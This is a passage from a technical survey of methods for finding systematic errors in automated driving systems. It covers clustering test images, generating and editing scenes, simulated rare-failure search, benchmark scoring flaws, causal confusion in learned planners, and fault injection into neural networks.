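2. **Cluster.** Fit a model in which each image belongs to one of several groups j. The fit maximises the product, over all images, of Σⱼ P(j) · P(z|j) · [P(y|j) · P(ŷ|j)]^γ, where y is the correct label and ŷ the network's answer. With γ = 0 the groups depend only on appearance, and a larger γ gives more weight to the type of error.
3. **Describe.** Average the embeddings in a group, subtract the average for the whole class, and choose the phrase whose embedding matches the result best.

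Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36 per cent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the group correctly in a little over a third of cases. In tests that used trained image classifiers, CLIP's embeddings outperformed the classifiers' own by nearly 15 percentage points. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security.

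Some clusters have no meaning that a person can use. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the celebrity portraits, its top group contained 64 per cent of all the misses, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". A developer could not tell from these descriptions that the classifier had trouble with hats. Another clustering method produced "a photo of a person wearing a hat", but not the combinations with the highest error rates. The comparison favours the attribute method somewhat, since it is based on how much the clusters overlap with groups from a fixed list of attributes. *VISLIX* (2025) addresses the problem of clusters without a usable meaning for object detectors by letting an expert explore the clusters interactively, with summaries from a language model.

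### Asking a language model for candidate groups

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines parts of both routes. A language model proposes conditions under which a detector might fail, some from general knowledge and some from captions of the test images. A vision-language model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition. A statistical test then checks whether errors become more frequent as the score rises. The conditions can express relations that separate labels cannot, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a rubbish skip that looks like a lorry.

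To test GH-ESD, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error in about 12,000 images of streets, everyday scenes and faces, and annotators marked the examples. For each kind, Zhang and colleagues took the ten objects that GH-ESD matched most strongly. On average, 73 per cent of these were examples of that kind, compared with 63 per cent for HiBug2, the best competing method, which searches combinations of attributes. GH-ESD produced 102 candidate groups, against 3,666 for HiBug2, so it has a much smaller multiple-testing problem. Its score was 62 per cent with conditions drawn only from general knowledge and 21 per cent with conditions drawn only from captions, which suggests that most of its accuracy comes from the language model's knowledge of what makes objects hard to recognise.

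Real test data would be harder, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all detector outputs outside the defined groups with correct answers, so the method never had to separate a systematic weakness from scattered errors. Their main statistical test also looks easy to pass by chance. It takes the steepest slope in any window of objects with similar scores, and a window can contain as few as five. If five objects score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which is the better choice for a safety team because it remained stable with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and performed about equally well.

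### Changing one attribute at a time

Even a large test set has few examples of unusual combinations, and *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) notes that collecting and labelling all of them is not feasible. One alternative is to generate the images. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) turn an overhead plan of the road and its objects into a realistic picture from the driver's position, which lets them choose attributes such as each object's location, orientation and colour.

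Another option is to edit a real image. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes one attribute, such as an object's colour or the weather, and keeps the rest of the scene. When an edit changes only appearance, the original labels remain valid, which saves most of the annotation work. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editor for driving scenes, can make edits as small as changing a pedestrian's clothing.

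The team runs the detector on both versions and compares the results for each pedestrian. Suppose the team changes the clothes of 1,000 pedestrians from light to dark. The detector misses 40 people it found before and finds 10 it missed before, a net loss of 3 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from the editing itself, so the team also regenerates the same people in their original clothes. If that causes a net loss of 1.5 points, only the other 1.5 points come from the darker clothing. This remaining loss is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that dark clothing causes misses on real roads.

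Editing programs also make mistakes that can look like detector errors. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) shows edits that failed to remove vehicles or change the weather as instructed, or that altered the original cars while changing the weather. If an edit moves a car, its old label is wrong, and a correct detection counts as an error. Yin and colleagues describe smaller changes that leak into the area around the edited object. They restrict each edit to a marked region, discard poor images, and use a second vision model to exclude bad regions from the evaluation. However, if the second model has the same weakness as the model under test, it may exclude the regions that would reveal that weakness.

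A team should also check that unedited scenes give similar results in real and synthetic form. *SceneCrafter* (2025) does this by running a 3D object detector on recorded driving images and on generated versions of them.

### Deciding when to stop

Situation coverage measures how many of the listed combinations of conditions a team has tested. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies it to degraded cameras. The paper sorts 22 factors, such as lens scratches, windscreen distortion and low light, into five types. Combining the possible states within each type gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total.

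Shahbeigi and colleagues use the grids to write requirements, but a team can also use a grid as a stopping rule, testing until every cell has enough independent encounters. If a detector misses nobody in 300 encounters, the team can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate in that cell is below 1 per cent. Reaching that level in 252 cells takes 75,600 encounters.

Separate grids leave out combinations across types, such as a scratched lens in low light. A single grid for all five types would have about 81 million cells. Teams often compromise by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. For the stop-sign detector that Hawkins describes, this reduces 1,728 combinations to 183 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. The team may then overlook a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

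Coverage also doesn't account for conditions missing from the list. A better stopping rule therefore adds the condition that the last few batches of new recordings have revealed no new weak group.

Datasets of rare scenes can help to supply examples of conditions missing from a test set. PeSOTIF is a public dataset of unusual traffic scenes, with labels on the objects likely to cause perception errors. ACDC contains street images taken in adverse weather. Because their creators chose difficult scenes, error rates on these datasets do not apply to ordinary driving. If a detector misses 15 per cent of the objects in such scenes, and one object in 1,000 on the road appears in such a scene, these misses add only 0.015 percentage points to the overall miss rate, though they may include fatal ones.

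Neither route can measure a miss rate for a condition that never appears in the data. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) found that Domino discovers only groups present in the dataset. The paper's own method avoids this limit by testing a classifier on written descriptions instead of photographs, which is possible when the classifier uses embeddings shared by images and text. Most detectors used in cars don't use such embeddings, so the team has to record or synthesise the missing scenes.

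Very small groups need similar caution. If the data contain ten police officers directing traffic at night and the detector finds them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The team should mark that cell as untested rather than passed.

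## Finding planning errors by searching simulated traffic

Sorting test images by attribute can expose a weak detector, but engineers look for planning errors in closed-loop simulation. The simplest method is to simulate random traffic and count the collisions, but for a good planner this takes far too many runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give the relative error of an estimate from N runs as about √(1/(Nμ)), where μ is the probability that a run fails. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent, a team needs

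N = 1 / (0.1² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁸,

or 100 million runs.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried random testing on a commercial planner for automated lorries. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the lorry while random noise distorts the vehicle's position as reported to the planner. They simulated this 2,000 times, which took 26 hours, and the lorry never collided. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at their computing price of $1.20 an hour. A large company could afford that once, but hardly after every software change. When a simple car-following formula was the planner, 40 per cent of random runs ended in a collision, so a search method that works on such a planner may find no failures in a commercial one.

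### Searching over scenario parameters

A search needs far fewer runs if each run shows how close the car came to breaking a requirement. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when a slower car cuts in ahead. The requirement is that the gap never falls below 2 m. The planner responds after 0.6 seconds and then brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². The search goes as follows:

1. Choose the parameters and their ranges, here the distance at which the other car cuts in and its speed.
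2. Define a margin that turns negative when the car breaks the requirement, here the smallest gap during the run minus 2 m.
3. Simulate a first batch of random combinations.
4. Create new combinations close to those with the smallest margins, and simulate them.
5. Repeat until the margin turns negative or the budget runs out.

If the other car cuts in 30 m ahead at 20 m/s, the margin is about 21 m. At 15 m/s, it shrinks to 5 m. At the same speed, a cut-in at 25 m reduces the margin to 0.3 m, and one at 24 m reduces it to −0.7 m, which breaks the requirement. If each run had returned only pass or fail, the first three would all have passed, and the search would have had nothing to guide it toward the failure.

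The margin has to suit the requirement. If it measures the smallest distance to any object, the search will favour streets full of parked cars, which the planner passes safely at 1 m. Distance would also be useless for finding the Waymo collision at the intersection where a police officer had ordered the car to stop. The car waits at the line until its software drops that order, so the margin is the same whether traffic hides the officer for half a second or for almost long enough to cause the error. The search would need an internal value, such as the time left before the tracker deletes the officer, and the simulation would first have to include an officer.

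Subset simulation, a similar procedure, estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it down into a series of more common steps. If one run in ten has a margin below 20 m, one in ten of those has a margin below 15 m, and so on for six steps down to zero, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 5,400 independent runs per step, about 32,000 in total, the relative error is 10 per cent. Real searches need more runs, because they create new runs by altering earlier ones, so the runs are not independent. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) use this technique, but say it works less well for scenarios with many parameters.

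### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement-learning agent to disturb the simulation at every time step, whereas scenario parameters are fixed when a run starts. The agent learns to cause the most probable failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing.

In the lorry tests by Warner and colleagues, the agent adds an error to the perceived position of the vehicle that cuts in. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that error's probability density, so less probable errors earn a lower reward. If the run ends without a collision, the agent also receives a large penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. The agent therefore earns the highest total reward by causing a collision with the most probable errors that can cause one.

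After 1,000 training runs, the agent caused collisions in 284 of 300 test runs (95 per cent), but these tended to repeat the same pattern and needed very improbable noise. The team also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30 per cent of noise sequences that bring the vehicles closest together. This produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and their noise was about as probable as in ordinary random runs. These nine are probably more useful to a safety team than the agent's 284. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had already found that adaptive stress testing tends to produce similar collisions repeatedly and to find unavoidable ones. They reduced both problems by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

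The noise model limits what such a search can prove. Warner and colleagues treat their noise as the most that the perception requirement permits, and argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. But their model assumes that the error at each time step is independent of the others, while real errors often persist. In the model, an error of at least one standard deviation in the same direction for ten steps in a row has a probability of about one in 100 million. A slightly crooked camera could produce such an error on every drive and still meet a limit on the typical size of errors.

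### Importance sampling

Stress testing finds failures but doesn't show how often they occur. Importance sampling can estimate the frequency by making failures common in simulation and then correcting for having done so. The team draws runs from an altered distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and weights each failure by p/q:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ p(run)/q(run), summed over the runs that fail.

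Suppose a car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in three particular frames, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.01. The true crash probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. If testers raise the miss probability to 0.5 in simulation, the car crashes in one of every eight runs on average. To correct for the change, they weight each crash by (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated crash probability is an eighth of that, which is again one in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 700 runs with this method, compared with 100 million at the original miss probability.

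*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that if the altered distribution produces the wrong failures, the weights vary enormously and the estimate becomes unreliable. A sampler that produces only one kind of crash can also give a small, stable probability estimate while missing a more common kind.

### Perception error models

A perception error model lets engineers test a planner with realistic inputs. It takes the true list of objects from the simulator, adds the kinds of mistakes that the real perception system makes, and passes the result to the planner. Engineers could instead render camera images and run the detector on them, but this is slow, and a detector makes different mistakes on rendered images than on real ones.

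*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general procedure for fitting perception error models to data. The researchers used it with the public nuScenes recordings and Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They compared camera, lidar and combined sensor setups in the SVL simulator, and concluded that the usual perception scores are a limited guide to safety.

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined an error model with importance sampling. They ran a camera-based detector on real street images from the KITTI dataset and recorded whether it found each of 37,498 labelled objects. They trained a small neural network on these results to predict the chance of detection from an object's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion. In the CARLA simulator, one car followed another at 70 km/h until the car in front stopped abruptly. At each step, the simulation used the network's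 predicted chance to draw at random whether the following car detected the one in front. Over ten rounds of 100 runs, the sampler learned to make misses more likely at the distances where they matter.

| Sampling method | Runs for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Every detection has a 50 per cent chance | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
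| Every detection has a 50 per cent chance | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned sampler | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50 per cent sampler produced the most crashes, but its estimate is more than 28 orders of magnitude below the learned sampler's. Nearly all its crashes included missed detections at harmless distances that weren't needed to cause the crash, so these crashes were practically impossible with the real detector.

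Even the learned sampler's estimate should not be used in a safety argument as it stands. The error model treats misses as independent given the object's position and other attributes, but real misses cluster. If the detector missed one stopped car in a million throughout the approach, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, 200 million times the estimate. The model also leaves out false positives, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. A team using an error model for such estimates should fit it to recordings of whole approaches instead of separate images like KITTI's.

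### Traffic that misbehaves plausibly

Other road users can also cause danger. A simple adversary would drive into the automated car, so researchers use traffic models trained on recorded driving. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic path in many small steps. During these steps, the software also pushes one chosen vehicle's path towards a conflict with the automated car. The rest of the traffic follows simple rules or its recorded movements. *RiskFlow* (2026) chooses the vehicle by how soon it could collide, and keeps its path within the limits of the road and vehicle dynamics.

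Another vehicle can follow a plausible path and still leave the car under test no chance to react. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards its adversary, a simulated vehicle trained to cause collisions, for a collision only if the adversary kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. A genetic algorithm then replays the adversary's actions from other starting positions and speeds, recombining and altering promising candidates. The combination found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the adversary alone. Clustering reduced about 200 failures per controller to 12 patterns, few enough for engineers to examine by hand.

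The safe-distance rule can also discard real planning errors. For the cut-in at 24 m, with the planner's car travelling at 25 m/s and the front car at 15 m/s, the formula in Dynasto requires a distance of 50 m because it allows for the front car braking to a standstill. The collision filter would reject any crash that followed. But the front car in the example keeps its speed, and a planner that brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 3 m/s² would stay almost 10 m behind it. Teams should calculate whether the car could have avoided the actual collision, as well as check whether the other driver behaved reasonably.

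The share of collisions that were avoidable varies between search methods. In one test setup in *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), it was about 24 per cent for one earlier method, 31 per cent for another and 40 per cent for the paper's own method. Searches also find many near-duplicate collisions. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 53 collisions in tests of Apollo, of which 14 were distinct.

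Warner and colleagues class a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking at more than 7 m/s². Four of their nine varied collisions met this definition. But the required braking rises steeply just before an impact, and on average it passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision. A planner that reacts late could therefore make an avoidable collision look unavoidable. To prevent this, the calculation should start from the moment the danger first became visible. An analyst should also check whether an earlier choice, such as the speed past a hidden junction, left the car too little room.

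### What closed-loop benchmarks reward

Public benchmarks are the main source of evidence about learned planners, but their scores measure different things:

| Benchmark | How the test works | Behaviour of other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | Scores one planned path of 4 seconds on recorded scenes | Replays its recorded movements |
| nuPlan | Simulates driving from recorded scenes; a common test set has 1,118 | Replays its movements or follows a simple formula |
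| Bench2Drive | Runs 220 short routes in CARLA, each with one difficult situation | Reacts to the car |
| AlpaSim | Drives through scenes reconstructed from recordings | Depends on the setup |

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from several benchmarks. For seven models, the distance between the planned and recorded paths did not predict Bench2Drive's driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-lowest score. NAVSIM's score was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The correlation was 0.45 for its collision component alone and 0.83 for its progress component. Eight models is a small sample, and Bench2Drive itself rewards progress, so these correlations don't show that progress matters more than avoiding collisions.

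How the simulated traffic behaves also affects how planners rank. Rule-based planners do well in nuPlan when the other cars follow a simple formula, but *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that this advantage disappears when a learned model controls the traffic.

A dangerous choice can earn a higher driving score than a safe one. Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that correctly stops at a blocked road after 40 per cent of its route scores 40. If it hits a vehicle while pushing past the blockage and then finishes the route, it scores 60.

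In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) observed this effect in CARLA. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars in 12 steps until it closed, and recorded at each width whether a model tried to pass and whether it touched anything. They also tested left turns across oncoming traffic with gaps of different lengths. Their "decision accuracy" is the average of the rate of clean passes where the car should go and the rate of stops where it should wait.

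| Planner | Stops at blocked gaps | Driving score at blocked gaps | Decision accuracy, all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 of 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
| TF++ | 12 of 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 of 12 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

A car that never moves would have a decision accuracy of 0.5, better than three of the five learned models and about the same as TF++. A model that stops at a blocked road may also still not wait for oncoming traffic. In the 29 cases where the gap in oncoming traffic was too short, TFv6 waited six times, and TF++, HiP-AD and SimLingo never did. Even the expert, which has direct access to the simulator's data, waited in only 13.

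Such an expert is also an unreliable guide to whether a scenario is solvable. In another test, a vending machine stood partly in the lane but left at least 2.32 m free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of 36. Bulat and colleagues therefore measure whether the gap is wide enough for the car. They also found that repeating one CARLA run with the same settings gave driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, so a team should repeat a failure several times before investigating its cause.

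AlpaSim counts front and side impacts as the car's fault but not rear-end collisions, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). A safety measure can therefore lower the at-fault count by replacing front and side impacts with rear-end collisions. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) added automatic braking to a learned driving model that had caused at-fault collisions in 35 of 150 scenes. With braking, nine of the 35 scenes ended well and nine still ended in an at-fault collision, but in 11 another vehicle hit the car from behind. If the following vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, some of these rear-end collisions would not happen on a road, where drivers can brake. A team should count rear-end collisions separately and rerun those scenes with traffic that reacts to the car.

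Conventional software can do badly in such tests too. The open-source stack Autoware.Universe passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026).

### Causal confusion

Many learned planners imitate recorded human driving. They learn which actions usually accompany which inputs, but the recordings don't show which input caused the action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and then moves off. A planner that always repeats the car's previous motion predicts 299 of these 300 frames correctly. In a closed-loop test, where the planner controls the car, it never moves off because the car's previous motion is always zero. Repeating the previous motion could also keep a moving car from braking.

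Researchers call this causal confusion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that a model can score competitively using only the car's motion and route instructions, without seeing the road. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes one early countermeasure, which is to randomly hide the car's past motion during training.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested for shortcuts by changing one feature of a CARLA scene and keeping the location and traffic the same. Across seven learned models, the share of successful runs fell by an average of 23 per cent. PlanT 2.0's score for steering around construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign that blocked the lane. TF++ failed completely when they removed the sign instead of the cones. PlanT receives the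 true position of every object from the simulator, so its failure must lie in planning, and training a detector on more images would not fix it.

The models also had trouble when the right action was unfamiliar. When a wall blocked the whole road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the scores of all four of the strongest models fell from about 100 to 0, even though TF++ has lidar. SimLingo hit pedestrians walking along its lane in 87 per cent of cases, and often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. These models learned from a small set of simulated situations, so a commercial planner with far more varied training data may rely less on shortcuts. A team can still test such a planner for them by removing a suspected cue but keeping the obstacle, then doing the reverse, and checking which change affects the path.

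### Driving models that explain themselves

Vision-language-action models describe the scene and their reasons in words before they output a path. This text may not determine the path, so an analyst may not be able to use it in place of the missing object list, for example to check whether the model detected a pedestrian. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chooses a path.

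In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning of four models, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had them plan again from the same images. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning, then compared the remaining change with the effect of blanking out the cameras. The edits had the largest effect on NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, whose path moved 19 per cent as far as it did without camera images. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless characters generally had more effect than changing what it said.

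Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited paths went in the stated direction. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The check may understate how often Alpamayo-1.5 follows its stated plan, because it uses only the end of the path. A car that moves right to pass a lorry and then returns to its lane has followed its plan, but may end up slightly to the left.

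Correct answers about a scene are not good evidence of safe planning. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly. Across models, the accuracy of these answers did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the paths planned for the changed scenes. A safety analysis can use a model's text to suggest what to investigate, but a statement such as "I am slowing for the pedestrian" does not show that the car will slow down, or that the pedestrian is the reason.

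### Analysis without an object list

An end-to-end model has nowhere to insert errors from a perception error model, but the analyst can still change the end-to-end model's inputs and measure its outputs.

One way to find planning errors is to vary a physical quantity, as Bulat and colleagues do with gap width, and find the point at which the behaviour changes. TFv6 usually attempts gaps wider than 2.82 m and passes cleanly from 2.84 m, so its decisions to attempt a gap closely match its ability to pass. SimLingo attempts every gap but usually passes cleanly only from 3.38 m, so its problem lies in deciding when to stop as well as in steering. Comparing how often a model attempts each gap with how often it passes cleanly therefore separates kinds of planning error without access to the model's internals.

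Another way is to erase an object, such as a pedestrian, from the camera images. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian probably wasn't the reason for it. Manalu and colleagues also had to erase shadows, reflections and the glow of tail lights, because these can reveal the erased object. They checked the edited images by hand and discarded those with visible traces. Even a clean edit tests only one moment unless the team repeats it in every frame of a closed-loop run.

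A team can also degrade the input until the path changes too much. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) did this in nearly 16,000 tests of the earlier model Alpamayo R1. A single noise limit for all situations was too strict for some of them and hid differences in severity. Scenes with stop signals tolerated more noise than ordinary lane-keeping, but their share of severe deviations was about four times as high. A requirement for an end-to-end model should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of situation.

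### From simulation to the road

A simulator can produce failures that would not happen on a road, which wastes engineers' time, or miss failures that would, which is more dangerous. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measured more than one of its main aspects, such as sensor data, driving behaviour and safety outcomes, and even those don't establish which differences change a test's result.

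Direct comparisons of simulated and physical tests mostly use small vehicles. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation correctly predicted 67 per cent of the disturbances that made a physical robot fail. Another 28 looked harmless in simulation but sent the real robot out of bounds. A robot's cameras and wheels differ from a car's, so the percentage won't apply to cars, but the absence of a failure in simulation is weak evidence that a disturbance is safe. Warner and colleagues did not test whether their lorry collisions would occur on a road.

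The simulator also has to suit the component under test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for planning may be unsuitable for perception, because reflections, materials and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. This is a particular problem for end-to-end models, which need realistic images throughout the run.

Learned video simulators (world models) can provide such images but may fail to show a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) checks for this by starting the simulation half a second before real accidents. It sorts the missing collisions by what happens instead: the other road user swerves or fades away, the automated car leaves its prescribed path, or the scene freezes. A planner tested in such a simulator could score well because the simulator left out the collision.

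A team should therefore re-enact a sample of its simulated runs on a closed track, with soft dummies in place of people and cars. The sample should include runs that the planner narrowly passed, because repeating only the failed runs can't reveal failures that the simulator missed.

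## Testing how hardware and software faults change the model's output

Searches in simulated traffic normally use hardware and code that work as designed. To find out what happens when something breaks, engineers use fault injection: they deliberately flip a bit, misalign a sensor or delay a message, and measure how the output changes. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fault model, which defines what breaks and for how long, and a location. A transient fault, such as a flipped bit in an intermediate result, affects one calculation. A permanent fault, such as a memory bit stuck at 1, affects every frame.
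2. Run the component without the fault and save its output (the "golden run").
3. Run it again on the same input with the fault.
4. Classify the result. The fault is masked if the output stays the same, and detected if a check reports it. Otherwise the component crashes, hangs or produces a wrong output without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.
5. Check the silently wrong outputs against the safety requirement.

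The last step is necessary because a changed output may be harmless. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), which covers nearly 42 million injected faults, counts a fault as critical if it changes an image classifier's top prediction from that of the fault-free (golden) run. This includes faults that make the classifier confuse two breeds of dog and faults that correct a wrong prediction.

Whether a fault causes a collision also depends on how long the error lasts. In the example of the pedestrian who steps off the kerb 40 m ahead, the detector can miss the first ten frames without causing a collision. A flipped bit in an intermediate result typically spoils one frame, but one in a stored weight remains until the software reloads the weights, so it could make the detector miss the pedestrian in every frame.

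### Why the location of a flipped bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127). For 0.5, the stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits raises the stored exponent to 254 and changes the number to 2¹²⁷.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
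| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 (a change of about 6 × 10⁻⁸) |

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the original value. If the top exponent bit flips in 1.5, the result is "not a number" (NaN), which software can easily detect. Most weights in a neural network are close to zero, and the same flip turns them into huge but valid numbers.

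Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, injected single-bit flips into three object detectors. Flips in intermediate results silently corrupted the output for 0.4 to 1.8 per cent of images, and flips in weights did so for 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. When its output was corrupted, YOLOv3 often reported dozens or hundreds of ghost objects in an image. Faster R-CNN produced no ghost objects on average but missed real ones.

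Average precision, the usual score for detectors, was a misleading measure of how faults affected YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. For YOLOv3 on street images, it fell from 89 to 34 per cent under weight faults, although only about 3 per cent of images were corrupted. For Faster R-CNN, it changed by less than 0.1 per cent, although 0.7 per cent of images lost about a third of their correct detections.

Qutub and colleagues also simulated bits stuck at 1 during a 126-frame video. When the top exponent bit of a weight was stuck, YOLOv3 had a 96 per cent chance of producing persistent ghosts, which covered over 81 per cent of the image on average. Averaged across all 32 bit positions, the chance was 3 per cent, and almost all of that came from this one position (0.96 / 32 = 0.03). A team that samples bits at random should therefore report results for each bit position separately.

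Sampling can also be too imprecise to measure rare dangerous faults. Estimating a failure rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes up to about 9,600 random injections. *TreeFI* (2026) reduces this number by grouping values by size, and its estimates for a small network stayed within 1 per cent of the results of exhaustive injection. But if faults are dangerous at only one location in 1,000, an error of one percentage point is ten times the rate being measured.

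Modeling faults as single-bit flips is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a simulation of a GPU's logic gates that took over three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip patterns, and some faults produced zeros, infinities or NaNs instead.

### Are transformers more fragile?

In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) compared ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with two Llama language models, which are transformers. When one bit per billion was flipped, ResNet-50 kept its accuracy, but every run of Llama-3.1-8B dropped to chance accuracy. Ko and colleagues suggest that transformers amplify a corrupted value and pass it from layer to layer.

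Size may explain much of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B has about 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so at this rate more than 100 bits flip in its weights, while usually none flip in ResNet-50's. At 100 times the rate, about 40 bits flip in ResNet-50's weights, and most of its runs collapsed too. Whether or not size explains the difference, a larger model in a car occupies more memory, so more of its bits will flip.

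*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) also reports that larger vision transformers are more vulnerable. Its tests never flip the top exponent bit, because that often causes infinities and NaNs, so they probably understate the danger to unprotected models.

### DriveFI and the search for dangerous faults

Injecting faults at random rarely finds one that endangers anyone. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents DriveFI, which selects faults with a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how the driving stack's variables influence one another.

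For each moment of a simulated drive, DriveFI calculates a safety margin, the distance to the nearest object minus the car's stopping distance. The Bayesian network predicts what the car's next state would be if a fault set one variable to a wrong value. DriveFI selects the faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or below. In one example, another vehicle cuts in on a motorway and reduces the margin from 20 m to 2 m. A fault that raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment causes a collision.

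The researchers tested Apollo in three scenarios with 2,400 moments each. They defined 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or a deleted obstacle. Each could be injected at any moment, which gave 98,400 candidate faults per scenario. DriveFI selected 561 faults across the three scenarios in under four hours. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 led to a hazard, mostly a collision with a pedestrian. All 460 were injected at 68 of the 7,200 moments. Typical examples were the moments when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake.

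About 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks caused no hazard. In 2,400 runs with random GPU faults in NVIDIA's driving stack, 1.9 per cent of the faults silently changed a driving command and 7.35 per cent made the software crash or hang. Most errors disappeared because new sensor data soon replaced the corrupted values or filters smoothed them out. There was also often no other road user nearby.

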